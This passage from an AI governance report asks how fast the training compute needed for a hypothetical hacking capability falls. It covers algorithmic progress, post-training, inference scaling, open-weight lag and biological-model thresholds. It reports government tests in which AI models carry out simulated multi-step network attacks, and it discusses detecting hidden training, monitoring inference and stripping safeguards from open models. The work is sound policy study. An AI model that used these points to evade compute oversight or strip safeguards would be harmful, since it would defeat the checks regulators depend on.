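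### Measuring the yearly gain

Some of the earliest measurements were of image recognition. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes how Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 published models in 2020 and compared the compute each needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012. The compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, which makes g about 1.7.

Epoch AI points out that this result depends on the level of performance the researchers choose as a target. An old method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer methods appear to have added little. If the target is hard, the old method might need a practically unlimited amount of compute, and newer methods appear to account for nearly all the improvement. Every later estimate has some version of this problem. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a rate measured on school maths problems applies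 to K.

Erdil and Besiroglu later estimated a faster rate for computer vision. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool, gives their figure as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or g = 2.5, with an 80 per cent interval from about 1.8 to 6.

For language models, the figure most people quote comes from a 2024 study by researchers at Epoch AI, MIT and Northeastern University. They collected more than 200 results from models published between 2012 and 2023, all measured by how well the model predicted standard collections of text. They then took the scaling law for loss from the previous section and replaced the number of parameters N and training tokens D with "effective" versions that grow with the date:

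Effective N = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and effective D = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of the model and Y₀ is a reference year. A model from a later year behaves as if it were larger and had been trained on more text than it was. The researchers looked for the values of a and b that best fit the losses. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, compute efficiency grows by a factor of e^(a + b) each year.

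MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4* reports that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months. That makes g, the factor by which the compute needed falls each year, about 2.8, usually rounded to 3. The study's 95 per cent interval for the halving time ran from 5 to 14 months, so g could be as low as 1.8 or as high as 5.3. Anson Ho, one of the study's two lead authors, writes in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that larger training runs had still contributed more to progress over the decade than better methods had.

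Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reached a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with test scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

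The two studies measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining and stops in 2023, before reasoning models existed. Scher's estimate is based on test scores, so it includes the gains from post-training. It also measures catch-up, meaning the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. A developer who is catching up can learn from the leader's published methods or from the answers of the leader's model.

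Once K exists, a regulator should care about catch-up, and record-holders are the right models to measure because a limit has to hold against the most efficient developer. But Scher's figure is probably somewhat too high. Later developers have had more opportunity to train their models for popular tests, and test questions leak into training data over time, so a newer model can look more capable than it is. Newer models also tend to compute for longer on each answer, so some of the apparent saving in training compute may be a shift of compute from training to running, which for K would exceed the $1,000 budget.

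Some errors go in the other direction. Many of the best proprietary models are missing because no good compute estimates exist for them. In a discussion of the article on the forum LessWrong, Scher agrees that this is a weakness but expects it to make the estimate too low. A few very large models, such as Grok 3, strongly influence some of the fitted lines, though Scher finds steep declines at capability levels that do not include them.

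Ho returned to the question in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and estimated the gain at several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more. Ho based this judgement on several lines of evidence and stresses that the evidence is poor.

Estimates can also agree without confirming each other, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists three similar estimates: the eight-month halving time from the 2024 study, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei of a factor of about 4 a year, and a factor of about 3 a year from a study called *Price of Progress*. The 2024 study measured the loss of models after pretraining, Amodei was giving an insider's impression, and *Price of Progress* started from the falling price of running open models and removed the part due to cheaper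 hardware. The price of running a model can fall without any change in the compute needed to train it.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, to AlexNet's level | 1.7 | 4.4 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Computer vision | 2.5 | 2.5 years |
| 2024 study | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 2.2 years |
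| Epoch AI, 2026 | Overall judgement | Several-fold, perhaps 10 or more | Perhaps a year or less |
| Scher | Test scores including post-training, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 7 to 10 months |

A gain of 3 is probably too low for a finished model because it leaves out post-training. A gain of 60 is best treated as a stress test. About 10 is a defensible working figure for K, but only in the sense that it is hard to disprove.

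### Steady progress or a few large steps

The decline formula describes smooth progress. If most of the gain came from a few inventions, the compute required for K might barely change for several years and then drop suddenly.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where past gains had come from. The 2024 study implied that pretraining had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments, removing one innovation at a time from a modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. At small scale, the innovations they tested gave a combined gain of less than 10 times. From published work, they estimated that innovations they had not tested contributed less than another factor of 10. Together, these explain a gain of less than 100 times, leaving a factor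 of more than 200 unexplained.

This is in large part because some innovations save more compute in larger models. For example, if a new design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and that factor doubles with each tenfold increase in scale, the design cuts the requirement by a factor of 64 at 10²⁵ FLOP. An experiment on small models would detect only the factor of 2.

The most important innovation of this kind was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Another was better advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. The research group reports in *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that improvements whose benefit does not grow with scale account for less than 10 per cent of the total gain when extended to the largest models. Ho has some smaller criticisms of this work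 but accepts its main point about how to read the 2024 study's method.

This changes what a regulator should expect for K. The historical average, a factor of about 3 a year, combines a few very large gains with many years of little progress. Without another advance as large as the transformer, the pretraining requirement may fall more slowly than the average. With one, the requirement could fall by a factor of ten or more within months, and the trend would not predict it. The gain would also probably be largest for the largest models, so regulators cannot rely on measurements from small ones.

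If progress comes mainly from running the same methods at greater scale, a cap on the size of training runs would also slow much of what looks like algorithmic progress. But a cap would not remove the gains from existing innovations, because anyone training at 10²⁵ FLOP can use them.

Data may matter as much as model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of published model recipes and public collections of training text, using one of each from several years between 2019 and 2025. They used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest size, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, so a developer could have either without the other.

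Together, these multiply to a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is lower than the 2024 study's figure, as expected with small models, public recipes and no post-training. Patel and Han also warn against dismissing the work on model design. Much of it made very large runs possible by keeping training from breaking down or chips from running out of memory, even though it saved no compute.

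The result for data may not hold at larger scale either. Small models have little capacity and benefit a lot from carefully chosen text, whereas the largest can learn from almost any useful text. Developers who filter heavily may also run out of text and have to repeat it, which gives worse results. Patel and Han note that leading models train on up to 100 times as much data, relative to their size, as would minimise training compute, so the quantity of data matters a great deal.

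Better training data spreads easily when developers publish it. The 2019 collection in the experiment held about 9 billion tokens, from web pages linked on Reddit. The 2025 collection is far larger and was filtered by a program trained to recognise useful text. Anyone can download it, so a developer below a compute threshold gets the improvement without having to discover it.

### The fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026

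These estimates all rest on models from 2025 or earlier. The most striking newer evidence is the record of pretraining loss that Pachocki published in November 2026. OpenAI had tested the base versions of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate the loss in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The model gives a probability to each token in the test text before seeing it, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 is what a model would get if it gave the right token a probability of 40 per cent every time. A loss of 0.76, around which OpenAI's models began to produce major results in mathematics, corresponds to 47 per cent.

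Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out an unreleased model. The lines meet in February 2026, and the later one is 7.1 times steeper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes the same pattern by model, with little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge drop between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

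Some of this could come from the measurement. The test set is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the graph's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the loss per token can stay level while the model improves. Failing to correct for this change would hide some progress in 2024 but would not explain a drop that began two years later.

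Assuming the drop is real, it could have two causes, and only one of them lowers the compute requirement. If OpenAI simply trained larger models, the loss would fall while the compute needed for K stayed exactly where it was. If OpenAI found better methods, the requirement would fall too. Researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

growth in effective compute = growth in actual compute × efficiency gain

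A falling loss shows only the combined effect of more compute and better algorithms. OpenAI's graph plots loss against dates, and Raschka would "love to see the same plot with training FLOPs on the x-axis". From that plot, a regulator could tell how much of the fall came from compute and how much from algorithms.

Suppose loss falls from 0.90 to 0.75 in a year, close to the recent rate. Suppose also that the scaling law holds with the exponents used earlier, so a tenfold increase in effective compute removes 29 per cent of the loss above the unavoidable minimum E. A rough estimate of the year's increase in effective compute then depends heavily on E, which nobody outside OpenAI knows for this test set.

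| Assumed E | Growth in effective compute | Efficiency gain if actual compute grew 4 times | Efficiency gain if actual compute grew 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 times | 1.7 | None |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 100 times | 25 | 10 |

The same fall in loss could have occurred with no improvement in methods or with a 25-fold improvement in a year. It therefore cannot narrow the range for g, even though it is the best record any leading company has released.

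There are two proposed explanations for the drop. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, g has risen, and estimates based on older models are too low. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, gives a less dramatic explanation. According to gw, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Its president described the model that broke the pattern, around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 or a closely related model followed five or six months later, which was long enough for another large training run. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and then caught up in scale.

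gw does not insist that this is right, only that it is the explanation to beat. That seems fair. A backlog produces a steep drop once, and larger runs do not lower the requirement for anyone. A regulator who raised g sevenfold because the loss was falling seven times faster would be making a mistake.

Efficiency may also have improved during the flat years. A company can use better methods to train an equally good model with less compute, instead of a better model with the same compute. The loss would then stay level while the compute needed fell. Without FLOP figures, such a period can't be distinguished from one with no progress.

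### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Another measure of how fast capabilities spread is how long it takes before anyone can download a model that has them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on the same scale. For each major open-weight release, Raschka found the date when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score.

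| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The lag grows after a release until a better open model appears. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, it matched a model that was 64 days old. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was then 177 days behind.

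Other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open models trail closed ones by an average of about four months on Epoch AI's general capability index, and calculates a gap of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. In METR's data, that length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the gap would shrink if both trends continued.

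These lags don't directly measure g. An open-weight developer might match an earlier leading model through better methods, by spending just as much on compute, or by learning from that model's outputs. Gaps in particular skills may also be larger or smaller than the gap in general scores. And companies may have had their best models for some time before releasing them, which would make the true lag behind the most capable existing model longer.

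The lag itself matters for a compute limit, though, because once somebody publishes a model that has K, other people need no training compute to obtain it. Their only remaining cost is the $1,000 running budget. At the lags in the table, a developer's lead over the public lasts two to six months.

### Whether the largest developers' lead rescues a fixed limit

The decline formula seems to imply that any fixed compute limit will eventually fail. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown partly answered this concern in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) by distinguishing two effects of better methods. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the largest, can do more with the compute it already has.

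Suppose g is 3 in a given year. A developer with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP can now train a model that would have needed 6 × 10²⁵ a year earlier, enough for K. A developer with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP can train one that would have needed 1.5 × 10²⁷, and may find capabilities nobody has seen before. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that large developers will tend to discover new dangerous capabilities first. Governments should therefore make sure these companies test their models and share what they learn, and should build defences or slow the capability's diffusion while few developers have it.

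The length of time depends on g and on whether smaller developers' budgets also grow. The table shows how long after the leader a developer with a tenth of the compute would reach K, if both use equally good methods.

| Yearly gain (g) | Smaller developer's compute stays fixed | Smaller developer's compute grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 11 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 7 months |
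| 60 | 7 months | 5 months |

The argument is sound if large developers use their compute well, but the weak scores of the very large GPT-4.5 suggest that they do not always do so. A smaller company that concentrated on hacking might reach K before a much larger one that was training for everything at once. Still, with equally good methods, more compute should generally produce more capable models.

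Suppose that the law sets a testing threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and never changes it. If K needs 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at first, the developer who discovers K is above the threshold and has to test the model, so the regulator learns that K exists. As methods improve, the compute needed for K falls to 10²⁵ FLOP after about 18 months at g = 3, eight months at g = 10 or five months at g = 60. From then on, developers can build K without telling anyone, but the government has had a warning and some time to act on it.

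Because the largest developers are ahead, a fixed threshold still has one use, which is to find out about new dangers early. For that purpose, the threshold only has to stay below the compute that the leading companies use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the compute used in the largest runs doubles about every six months, so these companies can cross a fixed threshold more easily every year.

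It does not preserve the other use, which is to cover everyone who could build K. Whether that matters depends on the kind of harm. If the danger is being weaker than an opponent, a leader's better model may be an adequate defence against K. But if K were the ability to design a pathogen, one designed by someone a year behind the leader would be just as deadly, and the leader's more capable model would help only if people had used it to prepare vaccines or other protection in time.

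The argument works least well for a prohibition. If governments forbid all training above 10²⁵ FLOP and everyone obeys, no developer will be far enough ahead to give the warning. The leading companies will all train just under the limit, and K will arrive in a legal run once the compute it requires falls to that level. Several companies could reach it at about the same time. A ban might delay K by slowing research, particularly if finding the biggest improvements requires large-scale experiments. But as long as g stays above 1, a ban at a fixed limit postpones K and does not prevent it.

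## Capability added after the main training run

A developer can also make a model more capable without improving its pretraining. The developer can train the model further with reinforcement learning, connect it to tools, train it on a stronger model's answers, or let it compute for longer on each task. With enough of this work, a model pretrained on well under 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP might pass the test for K. The compute required ranges from almost none to a great deal, and a count of training compute leaves out part of this work.

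### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare such different methods, researchers ask how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the improved model, and C′ is the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to match it. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP does as well with a web browser as a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP does without one, the browser's gain is C′/C = 5.

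Davidson and colleagues calculated the gains from published results and ran no experiments of their own. Most methods had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. The extra training usually took less than 1 per cent of the original compute. The models are from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

| Method | Gain | Extra training compute | Cost of running the model |
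|---|---|---|---|
| Training it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking it to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| Software that runs it as an agent | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Rating 100 possible answers and submitting the best | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training it on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |

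Many of the gains are minimums, because the available results showed only that an improved model beat some larger one. Each gain also applies only to particular tests. Training a model on examples and ratings from people gave a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions, but no gain on many other language tests. The figure is so large mainly because more pretraining does little to teach a model to follow instructions, so dividing the compute requirement for K by it would be a mistake.

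A regulator also cannot simply multiply the gains together. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* treats how well the methods combine as an open question and recommends measuring their effect on dangerous capabilities directly. Gains can also change with scale, so Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function f(C), such that the new method with C/f(C) FLOP matches the old method with C FLOP. A gain measured on a small model in 2023 is one value of that function, and the value at 10²⁵ FLOP may be quite different.

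Newer measurements are scarce. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites a gain of about 10 for reasoning models on three tests of science and mathematics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements after pretraining add a further factor of 3 each year. Neither figure is strong evidence about hacking.

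### Reinforcement learning on tasks

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. Developers improve this thinking with reinforcement learning, which makes the models better at splitting a problem into steps, noticing their own mistakes and trying another approach.

The compute used after the main training run has grown from almost nothing to a large share of the total. For Beam, it was between 6 per cent and a little more than half of pretraining compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining, and puts the amount at roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. Ord thinks the model improved surprisingly little given that much compute, perhaps because reinforcement learning is very inefficient for leading models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that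 there is little data and that developers have probably become more efficient at reinforcement learning since the first reasoning models.

The main accounting rules count reinforcement learning, but a figure for pretraining alone would miss about half of Grok 4's compute. MIRI's proposed treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. Even on the lowest estimate, Beam's reinforcement learning used nearly twice the post-training limit.

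### Tools and the software around a model

A language model only produces text. To hack a network, it needs software that passes its commands to a computer, returns the results to the model and prompts it for the next step. Developers call this software a scaffold.

A scaffold can also get around the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used a scaffold that replaced the earlier part of an attempt with a summary written by the model whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. The model could then keep working for millions more tokens.

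Writing this software takes almost no compute, so a compute count doesn't capture it. Training a model to use tools does count as training, but adds very little compute. The extra compute is used when somebody runs the model. Davidson and colleagues point out that far more people can improve a model this way than can afford to train one, and that they may do so after the developer has finished its safety tests. They suggest a safety buffer, in which safeguards apply before a model reaches the level of capability considered dangerous.

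### Distillation from a stronger model

A student model trained on a stronger model's worked answers can learn methods that would otherwise take far more training. In Davidson and colleagues' table, a small model that learned from detailed explanations shows a gain of about 10 for 2.5 per cent extra compute. That 2.5 per cent excludes the compute used to train the stronger model, which the European Commission also leaves out of its count. A small model can therefore acquire much of a large model's ability while staying far below the European threshold.

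Distillation normally requires a better model to learn from, but Ord describes how a developer could do without one. The developer lets a model think for a very long time, then trains a new version to give equally good answers quickly. The developer then repeats the process with the new version.

Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved by training on the results of its own search. A neural network suggested moves, a search through thousands of possible positions improved on them, and the network learned to predict the search's choices. Within 72 hours, the program could beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, winning 100 games to none. After 40 days, its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The lower rating is about the level of a professional player who makes every move on instinct.

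It is uncertain how far this would work for language models. Unlike a game of Go, many useful tasks can't be scored reliably. In 2025, Ord knew of no company that had made the full process work. Ruiloba Portilla finds that some of the conditions are in place, because models are getting smaller relative to their training data and much cheaper to run. The compute used to generate the answers would count as training compute under the AI Act. But Ord notes that the Act's threshold triggers oversight only when a developer puts a model on the European market, so a company could run many rounds internally before anyone outside knew.

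### Trading training compute for inference compute

A finished model can do better if it reasons for longer, searches through possible steps, or produces many answers and picks the best. In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, published in 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated how much training compute this could replace at the same level of performance:

| Kind of task | Reduction in training compute | Increase in compute per task |
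|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | About 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Tasks that can be split into steps | About 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Tasks with cheap automatic checking and harmless failures | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1 million times |

They had seen the last of these only in programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can test thousands of attempts and keep one that works.

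Suppose that a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can do a certain task for $10, and that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can do it equally well using 32 times as much inference compute, a factor in the middle of the range for most language tasks. The smaller model then costs about $320 per task. At Heim and Koessler's prices, training it costs $0.7 million instead of $7 million, and the $6.3 million saved covers the extra inference on about 20,000 tasks. A company with millions of customers would therefore train the larger model, but a criminal group with 50 targets would spend less overall with the smaller one, whose training compute is a tenth of the European threshold.

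The same trade affects the estimate for K, which assumes at most $1,000 of computing per attempt. If a model needs the full $1,000 to pass, then at the same exchange rate an attacker willing to pay $32,000 could use a model trained with a tenth of the compute, or 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

These exchange rates come from models that did little reasoning before they answered. Today's reasoning models already use extra compute when answering, so there may be less left to gain. Ruiloba Portilla made a newer comparison using a test of graduate-level science. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole test to score 70 per cent, and models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14. The difference in compute is probably smaller still, because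 a model with a tenth of the training compute typically has about a third as many parameters and does less arithmetic per token. All of this relies on outside estimates of training compute, which usually have wide margins of error.

Ord worries that laws based on training compute assume that this compute determines what a model can do. Ord suggests, for example, that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times more inference compute. Few people could afford that for everyday use, but somebody might pay for it for a few important tasks, such as getting information needed for a biological weapon.

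A thousandfold saving is too optimistic for most tasks. Even when answers are easy to check, Villalobos and Atkinson thought such a saving would take at least 100,000 times more inference. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* likewise says the trade works within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns among the models released in every half-year studied, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Barnett, who favours strict compute limits, mentored Ruiloba Portilla, but the finding agrees with the earlier work. The analysis leaves out the method behind the largest savings, which is to make repeated attempts and select the best one.

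Whether K allows those large savings depends on the target. An attacker can easily tell when an attempt has succeeded, because they then control the network. Failed attempts have no consequences in a simulation, but on a real network they may alert the defenders, who can then block the next one. A saving of 10 to 100 times seems a reasonable allowance for K, with 1,000 times as an extreme case for poorly defended targets.

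Ord favors keeping compute thresholds, since the models with the most training compute also benefit from extra inference and are still likely to be the most capable. Ord's suggestions include a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to reason at length, and more reliance on capability tests that allow a large amount of inference compute. The EU's Code of Practice already asks developers of the most advanced models to take inference compute into account, although a model's training compute still largely determines whether those duties apply.

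### Hacking scores and token budgets

The best evidence on extra inference comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. It measures the inference budget in tokens, counting everything the model reads and writes during an attempt.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

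McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, later looked at ten models' results on 71 hacking tasks. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. They also ran six models on tests in other fields, with budgets well above the usual ones:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
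| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the software tests rose little, partly because the usual budgets for those tests are already large. That doesn't explain the result on HealthBench, where hundreds of times more tokens made almost no difference. Feedback seems to matter. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit repeated answers added 25.2 points when it learned whether each one was right and 9.3 points when it did not. Hackers get that kind of feedback from the target, and the models in the hacking tests also learned whether they had succeeded, so the results are a fair guide to attacks where repeated failures go unnoticed.

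The token budget also affects how quickly models seem to improve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured hacking tasks by how long they take a human, and estimated the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For the leading models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the previous year, the upward trend was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

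AISI's test The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. None of the models analysed finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59 per cent and required no special skill from the person running the model. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

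In later tests, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI observed that scores can jump between versions of the same model. The Last Ones is no longer a difficult test, and by December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into a better-defended network in every completed run.

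The cost figure may matter most for K. At $10 for 50 million tokens, the $1,000 budget would buy about 5 billion tokens. If specialists stopped each attempt at 50 million, they would use a hundredth of what the definition of K allows. Some models that could have passed with the full budget would then fail, and the regulator would set the compute requirement too high.

### Whether heavy inference needs a large data centre

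Supporters of compute limits can reply that heavy inference also needs many chips. If large data centres are visible, a government could watch them for dangerous inference as well as for training.

A single attack needs far too little compute for this to help. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, an attempt by Beam that used 50 million tokens would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one A100 chip could do in two hours at top speed. The formula leaves out some arithmetic, and real chips run well below top speed, but even if the attempt took a hundred times as long, eight A100s would finish it in about a day.

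For a single problem, Ord's 10,000-fold increase doesn't change the conclusion. Ten thousand times the compute of a 256,000-token Beam answer is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would take one A100 about four and a half days at top speed.

The reply works better for large-scale harm. A million hacking attempts of 50 million tokens each would take 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 70 per cent of Beam's pretraining compute. Finishing them within a few days would take thousands of chips. Ord makes a similar point about the number of copies a company can run. If each copy needs 100 times more inference compute, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks, which limits the immediate effect of a new model. However, hacking attempts are independent, so an attacker could spread them across many small sites and several cloud companies.

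Inspectors who found the chips would still need to work out what they were being used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that programs can recognise AI training from a cluster's power use, network traffic and chip activity with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested them against customers who try to disguise the work. For inference, inspectors would also need to know what the model was being asked to do, and harmful requests would be hidden among a great many ordinary ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, faster than compute capacity.

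Governments have more control when a company keeps the model on its own servers. The company can then check who its customers are, record their requests and cut them off, however little compute they use. *Beyond Training* finds that the basic technology for 15 of 20 ways to govern inference is already in commercial use. But none of the 20 is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. People who download an open-weight model can also remove its built-in safeguards with further training.

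### Counting the same gain twice

A regulator who adjusts the estimate of K for both algorithmic progress and post-training may count some improvements twice. But the 2024 study that found a roughly threefold yearly gain covered only pretraining, so later improvements are additional to it. Multiplying that gain by Anthropic's informal factor of 3 gives about 9, close to the working figure of 10 for K.

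Scher's figures of 16 to 60 already include reinforcement learning, distillation and some of the growth in inference. A commenter in an online forum, in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, accepts that distillation accounts for part of the apparent efficiency of models such as Qwen and DeepSeek-R1.

Suppose the regulator divides 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by 10 for a year of progress, then by 10 again because reasoning models have a compute-equivalent gain of 10. The result is 5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the first factor already included the shift to reasoning models, this result is ten times too low, and a limit based on it would restrict many harmless models.

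The original estimate for K includes some of these gains too. The specialists tested finished models, so the scores already reflected any gains from reinforcement learning, tools or a stronger teacher. Only improvements made since the tests should lower the estimate further.

The total compute must also include the compute used to produce the gain. If a capability needs 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP without reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning has a gain of 10, then pretraining needs only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But if the developer uses as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, as xAI reportedly did, the total is 10²⁵ FLOP, so the requirement falls by a factor of 5 instead of 10.

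Falling prices raise the same problem. Ruiloba Portilla calculates that the cost of running a set of tests at a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 73 a year, so $1,000 buys far more capability than it did. Much of that fall comes from smaller and better-trained models, and the yearly gain in training efficiency may already include that part. Cheaper chips have a separate effect, because they let an attacker run the same model for longer with the same money. A regulator could separate the two effects by recording the running budget for K in FLOP as well as in dollars.

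## What the estimates show for biology, hacking and automated AI research

Capability K is a made-up example, and its four test results are tidier than those a regulator will find in practice. For biology, there is an official compute figure, but no published test supports it. Many test results exist for hacking, with almost no compute figures to accompany them. The best-known forecast of the compute needed for AI that could automate AI research spans 17 orders of magnitude.

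### Biological sequence models

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that set two compute thresholds. Developers had to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" (records of DNA, RNA or proteins), the threshold was 10²³. The order gave no reason for either number. Both were to apply until the Commerce Department set better ones. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

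Specialised biological tools use roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, which justifies a lower threshold for biology, but the order made it a thousand times lower. A year later, the same administration chose different thresholds when the US Treasury restricted American investment in Chinese AI. It used 10²⁵ FLOP for general models and 10²⁴ for biological ones, only a tenfold gap.

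Developers of biological models publish more about their training than the big AI companies do, so their compute is fairly easy to work out.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | BioMap and Tsinghua University | 6 × 10²³ | 6 times |
| Evo 1 (2024) | Arc Institute and Stanford | 2 × 10²² | A fifth |
| ESM3, largest version (2024) | EvolutionaryScale | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 11 times |
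| Evo 2, smaller version (2025) | Arc Institute and partners | About 10²³ | About equal |
| Evo 2, larger version (2025) | Arc Institute and partners | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 23 times |
| ProGen3, largest version (2025) | Profluent | Under 4 × 10²³ | Under 4 times |

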